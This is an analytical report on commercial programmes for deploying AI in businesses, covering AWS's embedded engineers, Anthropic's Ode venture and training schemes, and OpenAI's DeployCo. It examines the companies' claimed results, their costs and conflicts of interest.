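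Neither the NFL nor AWS gave a development time for NFL IQ in these accounts. Brantley's "just weeks" is the only indication.

### What "measurable from day one" measured

Brantley also said that engagement from fans and broadcasters, meaning their use of the products, "was measurable from day one", but neither he nor Amazon named a measure. Engagement can be measurable without being large or growing.

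The nearest thing to a usage figure comes from Band, who said that Fantasy AI received 10,000 questions in its first month, or about 330 a day. He did not say how many subscribers could have asked one, so it is unclear whether that is a lot. He also gave no figure for new or renewed subscriptions, which would be closer to what the league earns from the product.

Band also said that before launch, the league's fantasy expert found 90% of the test answers acceptable, meaning they passed "the smell test". The expert was checking for foolish advice, so the figure doesn't show whether fans who followed the advice won more often. If live questions resembled the test questions, about 1,000 of the first 10,000 answers would have failed the same check. Band said that user reports and logs showed no incidents in that month, so he presumably meant something more serious than weak advice. The first version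 had no way for users to give feedback in the product, which probably made it harder for the league to learn about weak answers.

Brantley's mention of broadcasters may refer to the league's own analysts, who write statistical notes for commentators and had started using the assistant to draft them. Band compared a note written by the assistant with an analyst's note on the same player. The two shared most of their main facts, but the assistant's note left out the player's 70 rushing yards after contact. Band also spoke of raising the team's output tenfold, but he didn't say how many notes it produced before or after, and the figure sounded more like a goal than a result.

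Neither the league's notices nor AWS's account gives an audience figure for NFL IQ. Such a figure could be compared with the more than 1.14 million visitors AWS has reported for the 2025 predecessors, Combine IQ and its companion Draft IQ. A much higher number for NFL IQ would show a gain over those earlier products.

### Smarsh: changing how 500 engineers work

Smarsh, based in Portland, Oregon, sells software that financial firms and government bodies use to archive and supervise their staff's communications. It has nearly 500 engineers in several business units. According to Caylent, Smarsh wanted to use AI throughout its software development but had to maintain security and be able to explain to an auditor how a change came about.

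Caylent embedded a team with Smarsh's engineers, and AWS's Innovation Center also took part. They built a shared platform on Amazon Bedrock for the agents that Smarsh's teams use, and introduced Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at each stage of development. Every agent on the platform works under the same coding standards and security rules. The platform also records what the agents do and how many tokens they use.

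Smarsh calls its approach "workflow, not seat", meaning that it builds AI into its development process rather than buying each engineer a license and leaving the rest to them. Product managers now use AI to refine a requirement before an engineer sees it. Engineers use agents to write specifications, code and tests, and to carry out long tasks unattended. AI also helps with security review and release. Some staff were skeptical at first, and an internal team holds office hours and demonstrations to persuade them.

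Caylent published these results without a date:

| Measure | Reported change | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and product capacity | $5–10 million freed in the first year | Hours saved, the value of an hour, the project's cost |
| Defect escape rate (the share of bugs that get past testing) | Down 15–40% | The starting rate and the period |
| Test coverage (the share of code that automated tests run) | Up 15–30% | The starting level, and whether the change is in percent or percentage points |
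| Lead time for changes (how long a change takes to reach users) | Projected to fall by 25% | A measured result |

Caylent does not explain the ranges. They could reflect differences between teams or uncertainty about a single estimate.

### Where the $5–10 million comes from

The money that Caylent's summary calls "saved in productivity" represents staff time, not a reduction in spending. The fuller account says Smarsh put that time into "innovation work", so its payroll presumably stayed about the same. The value of the time depends on what employees produced with it, and Caylent gives no figure for that.

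Estimates like this usually multiply the hours saved by the cost of an hour, though Caylent does not say whether it did this. Spread over 500 engineers, $5–10 million is $10,000 to $20,000 each. The median salary that US employers advertised for a conventional software engineer in 2026 was about $145,000. At that salary, the savings equal 7% to 14% of an engineer's time, or roughly three to five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. This is believable, and even modest compared with some claims for AI coding tools. Fewer hours would be needed if the calculation included benefits and other employment costs, which make an hour more expensive, or if it counted the product managers.

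Haranas reported only the top of the range for the money and the defects, and wrote that Smarsh's "AI ROI reached $10 million in one year". Return on investment (ROI) is a gain minus its costs, divided by those costs. Neither Haranas nor Caylent gives the price of the pod, the cloud services or the use of Claude, so the $10 million is the upper estimate of a gross benefit.

In Caylent's most dramatic example, teams raised test coverage from about 20% to almost 100% in one day, which would previously have taken weeks. This must describe particular pieces of software, because the general improvement was far smaller. An agent can also inflate coverage easily, since a test can run a line of code without checking that it does the right thing. The fall in escaped defects is better evidence because it measures the bugs that tests missed. Even a 15% reduction, the low end of the range, would matter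 to a company whose customers have to answer to regulators.

Some of the speed gains in Caylent's account were forecasts. The company expected projects estimated at six to nine months to "soon" take three months, or even a single sprint.

It would be hard to divide the credit for all this, because Caylent, the Innovation Center and Smarsh's own staff worked on the same platform, and Claude Code would probably have saved the engineers some time without any of them. Henderson, Caylent's chief executive, gives much of the credit to Smarsh. She told Haranas that the company had been clear about its strategy, budget and numbers before the work began, which is probably not true of most companies that ask for help with AI.

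### Caylent's plan for a third of its staff

Henderson expects that "one-third of our organization will fit the FDE model in the next year". Haranas does not give Caylent's total headcount, but if the 125 current FDEs and the 200 people Caylent intends to retrain make up that third, the firm has about 975 employees, about 13% of whom are now FDEs.

Henderson looks for people who combine engineering skill, fluency with AI and what she calls a high "customer IQ". Formal qualifications are apparently much easier to accumulate than this combination of skills. Kovar (2026) reports in *‘You Have To Be Willing To Take Some Risks’* that Caylent has about 1,400 Anthropic certifications, more than ten for every current FDE. If the estimate of 975 employees is right, some must hold more than one.

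Applied AI makes up about 40% of Caylent's business, and the company tends to start customers on short Claude engagements. These can begin with a workshop where a customer's engineers try Claude Code in their own systems. Caylent calls the workshop "the doorway" to larger programs. Its FDEs then work directly in the client's code, and Caylent promises that by the end "the running agents and trained teams are yours." According to Henderson, Caylent used to sell only to technology chiefs but now meets every part of a customer's business. An embedded engineer who understands how those parts work is well placed to find the next project, even if that isn't why the engineer is there.

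### Lyft, BMW and Jabil

Amazon's launch announcement also cites work for Lyft, BMW and Jabil. All three results come from the Innovation Center, before the new unit existed.

With Lyft, the ride-hailing company, the center helped "resolve driver support issues 87% faster". In a separate announcement about its partnership with Anthropic, Amazon describes the 87% as a reduction in average customer service resolution time, so an average of 100 minutes would fall to 13. Lyft's assistant runs on Claude through Bedrock, answers common questions itself and passes others to a person. Amazon doesn't give the actual times or the dates of the comparison, and it refers to drivers in one announcement and customers in the other.

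The average could also fall while drivers with serious problems wait longer. Suppose every issue once took 100 minutes, and the assistant now settles the simplest 90% in two minutes each. The average would still fall to 13 minutes if the remaining 10% took 112 minutes. To rule this out, Lyft would have to publish separate times for the issues that people handle, along with how often "resolved" issues come back.

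Amazon said the center worked with BMW "to reduce service disruptions across 23 million connected vehicles". The 23 million is the size of the fleet, not a result, and the announcement does not include the number of disruptions before or after. For Jabil, a contract manufacturer, Amazon mentioned an assistant for the factory floor but gave no figure.

### The other named customers

Amazon named five more organizations that were already working with its embedded engineers in June, without giving results for any of them. Other sources add something about three:

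- **Southwest Airlines:** Amazon (2026) announced on 17 June that the airline would move most of its technology to AWS by 2028. RTTNews reported that Southwest was also rebuilding its website with AWS's coding agent, Kiro, and the AI-Driven Development Lifecycle. These are plans and methods, with no outcome so far.
- **Cox Automotive:** The company's 20 agents in full production date from before the unit existed, and the count doesn't show what they saved or earned.
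- **The National Basketball Association (NBA):** AWS has described an AI system, built with the league, that measures what wins basketball games. Amazon's launch announcement does not connect it with the embedded engineers.

For Ricoh, the Japanese office equipment company, and the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, the launch announcement contains only a name.

Stevens reported on an interview with Alla Simoneau, who leads the unit's work on physical AI, at re:Invent in December. Her team works with startups and large companies for about 45 days at a time. Stevens names none of these customers and gives no results. Some of the unit's first engagements should have finished by then if they kept to the standard cycle, but large companies are often slow to approve public accounts of their operations.

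## Anthropic's services company and its own engineers

Anthropic has its own forward deployed engineers, but it leaves much of the work of installing Claude to other companies. In 2026 it helped found one of them, Ode with Anthropic (Ode), which sends small teams of engineers into businesses to build AI systems.

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) introduced the venture on 4 May, before it had a name. Anthropic founded it with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Apollo Global Management, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Sequoia Capital and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also invested. A release from Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the company's name on 15 July. It lists Goldman among the other investors instead of the founders and doesn't explain the change.

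The new company got its first staff by buying another firm. On 21 May, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported that the company had chosen Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that builds AI systems for businesses. Lowenstein Sandler, the law firm that represented Fractional, describes the buyer as the joint venture, not Anthropic. Two of Fractional's founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, are now Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer.

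Fractional gave up an 11-month partnership with OpenAI as part of the deal, but Ode can still use other companies' models. *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* (Dina, 2026) describes a "Claude-first" approach in which Ode uses rival models where Claude does not fit. Customers have to trust Ode's engineers to recognize those cases, even though Anthropic partly owns Ode.

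Anthropic gives the example of a customer that runs a network of physician practices, where clinicians spend hours a day on documentation, medical coding and requests for insurers' approval. Ode's engineers would meet with the clinicians and IT staff, then build tools that fit the way they already work. Anthropic's Applied AI engineers would help and support the customer over the long term.

### The $1.5 billion

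Press accounts generally put the investors' commitment at $1.5 billion, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor the July release gives an amount. Fortune (2026) traces the figure to the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited people familiar with the matter. Fortune also calls the money "committed capital", which usually means investors have promised to pay it when the company needs it.

According to a later *Journal* article, which Parekh (2026) summarized in *AI*, Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman each committed around $300 million. That leaves about $600 million of the roughly $1.5 billion total for the other six investors, an average of $100 million each. If ownership is proportional to investment, each of the three lead partners owns about a fifth of Ode and none controls it. The two releases describe Ode as a standalone company but don't give the ownership shares.

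The $1.5 billion is very large for the number of people. According to Parekh, Ode has about 160 engineers. At the median advertised salary for the role, about $188,000, they would cost $30 million a year, and the money would last 50 years. Ode's engineers are mostly senior and surely cost more, but even at three times that salary it would last over 16 years. The investors must be paying for rapid growth or more acquisitions.

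### Why investment firms want a services company

Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman are private equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more profitable and sell them some years later. Buyers often price a company at a multiple of its annual profit, so a lasting saving can add several times its yearly amount to the sale price.

Suppose a private equity firm owns a manufacturer that earns $50 million a year and would sell for ten times that, or $500 million. An Ode project costs $3 million and cuts the manufacturer's annual costs by $5 million, which would raise the sale price to $550 million. Even if the project had a one-in-five chance of working, the expected gain in the sale price would be $10 million, more than three times the project's cost. If it works, the firm can try something similar at the next manufacturer it owns.

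Private equity firms also have a defensive reason to invest in Ode. Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) reported in March, during the talks, that AI was threatening to "gut their portfolios". A firm that owns software companies could lose a lot if those companies' customers start building the same software with AI. A stake in Ode would offset some of that loss, and Ode's engineers might help the companies adapt.

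Ode gets a ready market in return. The founders' joint release, which GIC (2026) published, says the company will benefit from the investors' network of "hundreds of companies". Quartz (2026) reported that the first customers would include some of those companies as well as independent ones. A new consultancy normally has to find each customer and persuade it to trust an unknown firm with its data. Ode can start with an introduction from the customer's owner, which is cheaper and probably much quicker. But sales to the investors' companies are weaker evidence of demand than sales to independent ones.

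Two of the investors, Apollo and Blackstone, have another reason to want more businesses to use Claude. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reported that a group involving both firms was seeking about $35 billion to finance computing capacity for Anthropic. Anthropic will find it easier to pay for that capacity if its sales keep growing.

### When the customer's owner also owns the supplier

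An investment firm has less reason than it might seem to make its companies overpay Ode. Suppose the firm owns 60% of the manufacturer and 20% of Ode. If Ode overcharges the manufacturer by $1 million, the firm loses $600,000 through its stake in the manufacturer and gains only $200,000 through its stake in Ode, so it should want a fair price.

The result can change if the firm expects to sell its stake in Ode. If buyers value Ode at five times its annual revenue, the extra $1 million adds $5 million to Ode's price, and the firm's share of that is $1 million. The manufacturer's loss stays at $1 million, because a buyer of the manufacturer will probably disregard a one-off cost. The firm then comes out ahead, while the owners of the other 40% of the manufacturer lose $400,000 and gain nothing. A private equity firm may also hold the two stakes in separate funds with different investors.

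A manager at such a company might worry more in practice about the choice of supplier than about price, even if price is the bigger worry in theory.

That manager might prefer another supplier but find it awkward to turn down one that the owner has invested in. At Blackstone, Rodney Zemmel has a role on each side. Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic* quotes him as a member of Ode's board and the global head of Blackstone's operating team.

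Companies can handle this in ordinary ways, such as asking for competing bids or having directors with no interest in Ode approve the contract. Anthropic's announcement and the July release mention no such safeguards, though the investors may well have them. There is no public evidence that anyone has pressed a company to hire Ode.

Payment by results would give customers some protection, because Ode would earn less when a project failed. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that Ode wants to be paid this way, and that private equity firms and AI companies are still working out how to charge. But someone would have to decide what counts as a result, and an owner with a stake in both companies could influence that decision too.

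### Growth since the launch

Ode had roughly 100 engineers when it took its name in July, and more than half of them had founded startups. A Blackstone executive described them as special forces, not an army (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). But Taylor finds it "pretty easy to imagine this as a trillion-dollar company someday".

On 20 August Ode announced its second acquisition, Casper Studios, without giving a price. Ode builds custom systems for a company's hardest problems, while Casper sets up Anthropic's existing products for many employees at once, for example by connecting Claude to the software they already use. Casper's staff may account for part of the increase from 100 engineers to the 160 Parekh reported six days later.

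Ode's engineers work in pods of three at one customer, the Chamberlain Group. If every pod were that size, 160 engineers would make about 53 pods, and Ode could serve only a fraction of its investors' hundreds of companies at once, even if it took no other customers.

In October Anthropic and a different partner, the private equity firm Hg, were setting up a European consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (The News International, 2026) reports that it will be an independent company that embeds consultants and engineers in European businesses, and that the partners planned to launch it by the end of 2026.

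### Ode's named customers

Published accounts name four of Ode's customers, and Ode's founders have invested in all four. Blackstone owns Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers. It also bought the software company Sphera in 2021 and a majority of the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman in 2025. Hellman & Friedman invested in Baker Tilly, another accounting firm, in 2024. Ode plans to sell well beyond its investors' companies, but it has not yet published a result from any other customer.

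The only measured result comes from Sphera, where Ode says it and Casper reduced "bottlenecks from time-intensive operational tasks by 70 percent" (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*). Ode built an internal tool, and Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. The 70% could refer to hours of work, days of waiting or the number of tasks that get stuck, because there is no standard unit for bottlenecks. Millward gives no starting figure, cost or amount of money saved.

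Chamberlain's figures are much larger, but the main one is a forecast. Ode's engineers are helping the company build a "digital doorman" that uses home cameras to announce packages and recognize familiar faces. Parekh reports that Chamberlain expects $500 million in annual revenue from this business by 2030, up from the maximum of $160 million it had projected before the venture.

The $340 million difference is revenue, not profit, and Chamberlain will have to make and sell many cameras to earn it. Some of the increase may come from a better product plan that had little to do with the engineers. The forecast appeared less than four months after Ode's founding, too early for sales to confirm much. Chamberlain's other reported gain is an advertising campaign that was ten times cheaper to run with AI tools, but Parekh doesn't say how much it cost or what part Ode played in it.

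At Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, Ode's engineers were still mapping how auditors work so that AI agents could take over some steps. Parekh reports no results from either firm.

### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic's Applied AI engineers work alongside Ode's, and Anthropic also has forward deployed engineers who put agents into production at large enterprises. It does not appear to have published how many of these engineers it employs. The July release quotes Garvan Doyle as head of forward deployed engineering for the Americas, which suggests Anthropic has teams elsewhere. Ode's 160 engineers do not count toward Anthropic's headcount, although some Anthropic staff work inside Ode's team.

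In *How Anthropic's engineers turn ideas into AI agents*, Anthropic (2026) sets out the method these engineers use. It has 13 steps in five phases:

1. Prioritize: decide whether the work suits an agent, whether the agent is worth building and whether the organization is ready.
2. Discover and design: study how staff do the work today, then design the agent and agree on the standard it must meet.
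3. Build and evaluate: make a prototype, write tests, improve the agent against them and run it in "shadow mode".
4. Go live: decide from the evidence whether to launch.
5. Sustain: keep the agent working after launch.

In shadow mode, an agent handles real work that the usual staff also continue to do. At the invented home insurer, the agent would receive each morning's burst-pipe claims and propose payments, but only the adjusters' decisions would count. The engineers could then compare the agent's proposals with those decisions. This would test the agent on claims involving storms and upstairs apartments, which the analyst's 200 closed claims had left out, without putting any money at risk. It would not show whether adjusters become careless once they can see the agent's answer, so the insurer would still need to watch for that after launch.

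Anthropic's engineers find that most of the time between prototype and production is spent on obstacles like those the insurer met after its pilot, such as getting access to systems and approval from the people responsible for risk. They have seen projects reach their first security review a week before launch. The standard agreed in the second phase is meant to prevent another common delay, in which the customer keeps changing what the agent must achieve.

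Anthropic published the method so that enterprises could follow it with their own staff, and it plans to train 10,000 engineers for the same purpose. No named customer appears to have published a measured result from a project that Anthropic's own engineers led.

### The Claude Partner Network

Anthropic says that Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and other consultancies in the Claude Partner Network lead the work at the world's largest enterprises, while Ode is for mid-sized companies. These roles overlap in practice, since Anthropic's own engineers also work at large enterprises and smaller consultancies in the network can serve the same companies as Ode.

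Ode is joining the network, so Anthropic now owns part of a member that may compete with the others. Fortune described the venture as direct competition for the world's largest consulting firms. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, presented it as extra capacity, saying demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". Both descriptions could be right while there is more work than consultancies can do, but the firms would have more reason to mind a competitor if demand slowed.

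Apollo has two stakes in this competition. Millward notes that Apollo's funds bought Trace3, a Californian technology firm, in 2025. Trace3 announced a partnership with Anthropic in August 2026 to help businesses adopt Claude, which Ode also does.

Anthropic reportedly set aside $100 million for the network in 2026 and planned to make its partner-facing team five times larger. The May announcement gives neither figure and mentions only continued investment in "programs, funding, and teams". The network also has a services track that ranks consultancies. Casper reached the rank of Select Services Partner in June, two months before Ode bought it.

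The services track reportedly ties some payments to outcomes, which could mean very different things. If Anthropic paid a partner when a customer's costs fell, the partner would have a reason to choose useful projects. But if it paid when the customer used more Claude, the partner could earn more from an agent that wasted tokens. The early version of the NFL's assistant, for example, used 1.3 million tokens on one question.

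One partner, the engineering firm Blank Metal, does have a named customer and a published result. Anthropic's *Wondr Health scales trusted health coaching with Claude* describes how the firm helped Wondr, a digital health company, build an AI coach for its weight management program. Wondr's team tested the coach on more than 700 questions before any participant used it. New participants used to need 30 to 60 minutes to get started and now have a 10-minute guided conversation. Unlike Sphera's 70%, this is a clear measure with figures for before and after. It matters more to Wondr and the employers who pay for the program, though, whether participants lose more weight or the company can serve more of them at the same cost.

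## Claude Frontier Academy: training 10,000 engineers

Claude Frontier Academy is Anthropic's program to train other companies' staff as Frontier Deployed Engineers. Anthropic launched it on 2 October 2026, two weeks before TechRadar reported that AWS and Anthropic were deploying "thousands" of engineers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026), it has committed $100 million to train 10,000 people by the end of 2027. The first groups come from five consultancies (Accenture, Bain, Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey), two banks (Morgan Stanley and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

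Anthropic says it is training engineers because few people can make AI work inside a business. It calls them "the hardest talent to find" and says a small group of them accounts for an outsized share of what its customers get from AI. Anthropic also has a commercial reason. IT之家's *Anthropic斥资1亿美元培养前沿部署工程师，聚焦五大人才特质* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the academy's two leaders, notes that Anthropic is preparing for a very large stock market listing and that the training should increase the use of Claude.

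### How the residency works

The academy's first program is the Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency. According to *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026), employers nominate senior software engineers who still write code. The selection criteria include engineering fundamentals, communication skills, and experience building with large language models and helping others adopt AI. Nominees don't need to have built an agent, but each must bring a named Claude project to lead. Employers check their eligibility with the Anthropic account team that sells them Claude.

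The training begins with four days in person in San Francisco, New York or London. For the first three, Anthropic's engineers and licensed instructors take the group through simulated deployments, from choosing a use for Claude to the security review (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Commits $100 Million To Train 10,000 AI Engineers*). On the fourth day, participants take a graded practical exam on a new scenario. Those who pass return to their employers as residents and spend 12 weeks leading their own projects, with support from Anthropic's engineers. They then take a final assessment for the Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer badge. Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027.

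Suppose the invented home insurer nominates the engineer who maintains its payment system, with the burst-pipe claims agent as her project. She already knows why the old claims system is hard to connect to and whom to ask about payment limits, both of which an AWS pod would have to learn. She will also still be at the company if the agent starts making odd decisions in its second year.

She may struggle to finish in time. She has twelve weeks, or 84 days, and AWS expects a pod of five or six engineers to take 45 to 90 days to reach production. The insurer's approval committee will not meet more often to help her finish. Millward reports that the badge depends on an assessment, and mentions no requirement that the agent be in production or save the employer money.

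Anthropic compares the program to the training of doctors, who learn from practitioners and treat real patients before they work alone. The comparison is a little generous, since a medical residency takes years. But the trainees are already senior engineers, and 12 weeks on a real project should reveal more about them than an exam. AWS, by contrast, grants credentials to partners' engineers based on practical tasks in environments it provides.

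Shambhavi, who heads strategy and operations for Anthropic's partnerships, told Millward that companies had consistently asked for this part. She said that in their experience, applying Claude to actual work "is what makes this real". Farnsworth, the president of Dice, similarly advised job seekers in Fortune to look for chances to put AI into real workflows in their current jobs and to record what changes.

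### Whose engineers they are

Anthropic will train these engineers, but their employers will deploy them. The five consultancies can send theirs to clients, while engineers from the two banks and the drug maker will presumably work on their employers' own systems.

Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of business development and partnerships, wants to train engineers who already work inside the enterprise. He told Millward (2026), in *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*, that they are the ones who know its systems, data and constraints. An engineer who builds a claims agent for the insurer that employs her is not a forward deployed engineer in the usual sense, because no supplier sent her there. The difference is easy to miss because Anthropic calls its trainees "FDEs", for "Frontier Deployed Engineer", which has the same initials as the older title.

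Engineers already at work in October also can't have come from the academy, because the program was two weeks old when TechRadar published its article and nobody had earned the badge. "Anthropic deploys thousands of engineers" is therefore wrong about both the employer and the date, and should read "Anthropic plans to train thousands of engineers to install Claude." Customers may prefer this arrangement, since an engineer on their own payroll doesn't leave at the end of an engagement.

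### What $10,000 per engineer pays for

The $100 million comes to $10,000 for each of the 10,000 engineers. Corfield said the whole sum would go into the residency, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a breakdown. The money could cover instructors, rooms, exam design, the time of Anthropic's engineers during the 12 weeks, and the Claude usage that the projects require. If the total includes the cost of existing staff, or free Claude usage valued at its normal price, Anthropic's new spending will be less than $100 million. Any fee from employers would reduce the net cost further, but it is unclear whether they pay one.

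The sum would pay for a decent amount of teaching. The median advertised salary for an FDE is about $188,000, or roughly $43,000 for 12 weeks. If one FDE supported ten residents full time, that would be about $4,300 per resident. Anthropic's own engineers probably earn well above the median, but even at double the salary, some money would be left for the four days in person.

Anthropic's contribution per trainee almost certainly does not include the trainee's pay. An engineer on $145,000, the median salary advertised for conventional software engineers, earns about $33,000 in 12 weeks, more than three times that contribution. The employer gets 12 weeks' work on a project it presumably wanted, so it mainly loses the four days spent on training, the travel expenses and the other work a senior engineer would have done.

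The academy's $100 million is separate from the $100 million that Anthropic had already set aside for the Claude Partner Network, though Northeast Herald reported that some of the earlier money would also pay for training. Adding the two together could double-count some spending if a consultancy's training can count toward both.

### Anthropic's other training

Anthropic already trains far more people in less depth. The figures in this table are its own, as it gave them to Millward in October:

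| Program | What participants do | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Academy | Take online courses, of which there are 27 | About 8 million visitors |
| Claude certifications | Pass an exam | More than 175,000 certifications across 46,000 companies |
| Basecamp | Complete an immersive program based on what Anthropic's Applied AI staff learn | About 4,000 people |
| Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency | Spend four days in person, then lead a real project for 12 weeks | 10,000 planned by the end of 2027 |

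Claude Academy is a site for the general public and, despite its name, is separate from the residency. Anthropic says it should help people use AI safely and effectively. Its 8 million visitors include anyone who opened a page, so the number doesn't measure how many people learned something.

Anthropic reported 10,000 certified consultants in June, 36,000 in July and 75,000 in August. The 75,000 in August held about 85,000 certifications, so some had more than one, and the 175,000 certifications in October must belong to fewer than 175,000 people.

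The number of companies grew even faster, from nearly 2,000 in August to 46,000 in October. The August figure covered only partners, and the average number of certifications per company fell from more than 40 to fewer than four. Anthropic probably began to include customers and other firms where one or two employees had passed an exam. If so, the two figures cover different groups and don't show a 23-fold increase.

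Corfield says Anthropic is making its exams hard, and he scorns rivals' promises to train people by the million. A pass rate would help show how hard the exams are. Consultancies' clients may not care much about the difficulty. Geoffroy Pajot, who runs AI partnerships at Capgemini, told Millward that clients do not ask about "certification counts or training volume", but want engineers who know firsthand how to solve their problems.

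Basecamp is a better guide to whether 10,000 is realistic. The residency would have to train two and a half times as many people as have completed Basecamp, and it requires much more of each of them. Residents need nearly 13 weeks to get from the first day in person to the final assessment, so the last group would have to start by early October 2027. Anthropic would therefore have about a year from the launch to admit everyone, an average of 192 engineers a week, or 64 in each of the three cities. If a fifth of them failed, it would have to admit 240 a week.

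This seems possible if licensed instructors do most of the teaching and Anthropic adds cities. The 12 weeks are likely to be the difficult part. At 192 new residents a week, about 2,300 would be leading projects at any one time, all entitled to help from Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic could make the target easier to reach by counting everyone who attends the four days as "trained". When Millward asked how the company had arrived at 10,000, Corfield described the skills the job requires and gave no calculation.

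### How scarce these engineers are

Most of the evidence for a shortage comes from job advertisements. Rijo cites data from the recruitment site Indeed showing that postings for forward deployed engineers rose more than 800% in nine months of 2025. *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026) puts US postings at more than 7,300 from January to September 2026. Nazarova runs Evil Martians, which rents out such engineers and advises AI companies to rent before they hire, so the firm benefits from a shortage.

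These numbers count advertisements, which correspond only loosely to jobs. A company may post the same vacancy several times, or hire five people through one posting. Renaming existing jobs also inflates the count, and Kanchwala reports figures from the data firm Draup that suggest some renaming at consultancies. Five large consulting firms advertised 1,404 FDE jobs in the year to May 2026, while their total postings fell by roughly 24%. They may have moved money from other roles into this one or renamed some of those roles.

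Demand may also have cooled a little, at least in India. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) cites Indeed data showing that postings there were nearly 19 times as high as a year earlier in June 2026, nearly 16 times in July and just over six times in August. Part of the decline could be due to higher numbers in the summer of 2025, but Indeed also described demand as moderating after June. The same may not be true of the United States.

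Job advertisements show how many FDEs employers want, but a shortage also depends on how many are available. Pay is more informative because employers generally raise it when they cannot find people. In the Lightcast data that Fortune published, the median advertised salary for FDEs is about 30% above that for conventional software engineers, though some of the difference may reflect seniority and location. The title also covers very different jobs. Rijo found one at the advertising technology firm PubMatic in New York that paid $200,000 to $300,000, and one at the marketing data firm Adverity in London that paid £65,000 to £90,000.

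Washington Technology's *A subset of the tech talent supply crunch to watch out for* (2026) reports a study's estimate that 17,000 FDEs work in the United States but only 2,000 of them, about 12%, have the record of results employers want. The smaller number depends heavily on the study's threshold for that record. Someone who took the job in early 2026 may be capable but not have finished a project yet, and many people must have taken the job recently if postings grew ninefold in 2025. The study is therefore better evidence of a shortage of experience than of ability.

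The residency offers experience, so the program at least addresses the right problem. Ten thousand graduates would be five times the study's 2,000, but they will come from several countries and have completed only one project. They also will not fill the advertised vacancies, because they already have jobs.

Some of these engineers may change jobs. At the median salaries, an ordinary software engineer who becomes an FDE elsewhere gains about $43,000 a year, and the badge will make these engineers easy for recruiters to find. An employer that nominates its best engineer therefore risks losing that person, and Anthropic's $10,000 does not cover that risk.

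### Claude Corps

Anthropic does pay to place people inside organizations through Claude Corps, but they are beginners and the organizations are nonprofits. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps*, the company has committed $150 million to train 1,000 people early in their careers and place them for a year at 400 or more nonprofits, including food banks, YMCAs and a marine conservation group. Fellows earn $85,000 plus benefits and receive five hours of training a week. They do not need a degree or, according to CodePath's *Claude Corps*, a coding background. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science, is their legal employer.

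Claude Corps' budget comes to $150,000 per fellow, 15 times the academy's figure per engineer. Most of the difference is the fellows' salaries, which Anthropic pays. Each host also receives a $10,000 grant, according to The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge*, which would total $4 million for 400 hosts. After salaries and grants, about $61 million would remain for benefits, training, Claude usage and administration.

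The first 100 fellows were due to start on 19 October 2026. Anthropic planned the second group for January 2027 but moved it to March, and the third will start in August. Those two groups will need 900 fellows in total for the program to reach 1,000.

Social Finance, a nonprofit and registered investment adviser, will measure the results. It is supposed to examine how far the hosts have advanced their missions and how the fellows' skills and career prospects have developed. The fellows' outcomes are fairly easy to measure, since Social Finance can record what jobs they get and what they earn. The hosts' progress is much harder to compare. A food bank might have its fellow forecast how much food each pantry will need, and could then count the meals it delivered. A counseling service for veterans would need a different measure. Neither organization could tell from its own figures what would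 have happened without the fellow.

Because the start dates are staggered, Social Finance could avoid this problem by comparing hosts that received a fellow in October with similar hosts that have to wait until August. It would need to record the same measures at both groups before the fellows arrive.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said the company would evaluate the program after its first year and decide whether to continue and expand it (Gamboa, 2026, *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively*). The first fellows will not finish until October 2027, two months after the last group is due to start, so a poor result could stop an expansion beyond 1,000 fellows but would come too late to change who gets the first 1,000 places.

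Social Finance, the evaluator, is also responsible for setting up long-term financing so that Claude Corps can grow, which gives it some reason to hope for good results. Fortune ran its version of Gamboa's story under a headline with a broader criticism, that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". Critics can also point to CodePath's rule that a nonprofit must be a Claude customer before it can host a fellow. The Next Web reports that hosts receive free Claude credits as well, so a fair evaluation would check whether they still find Claude worth paying for after the credits run out and the fellow leaves.

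## OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce: rival programmes

OpenAI has raised more money for this work than any competitor has announced. The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, launched on 11 May 2026 with more than $4 billion, which OpenAI said it would use to expand and buy other firms. Like Ode, DeployCo is a separate company backed by private equity. OpenAI owns most of DeployCo and controls it, whereas Anthropic appears to own about a fifth of Ode.

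### The $4 billion and who owns DeployCo

DeployCo's 19 outside partners are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators (firms that connect a company's software systems). OpenAI's announcement names 15 of them. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. The Spanish bank BBVA also invested. Goldman Sachs is the only backer of both DeployCo and Anthropic's venture, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026).

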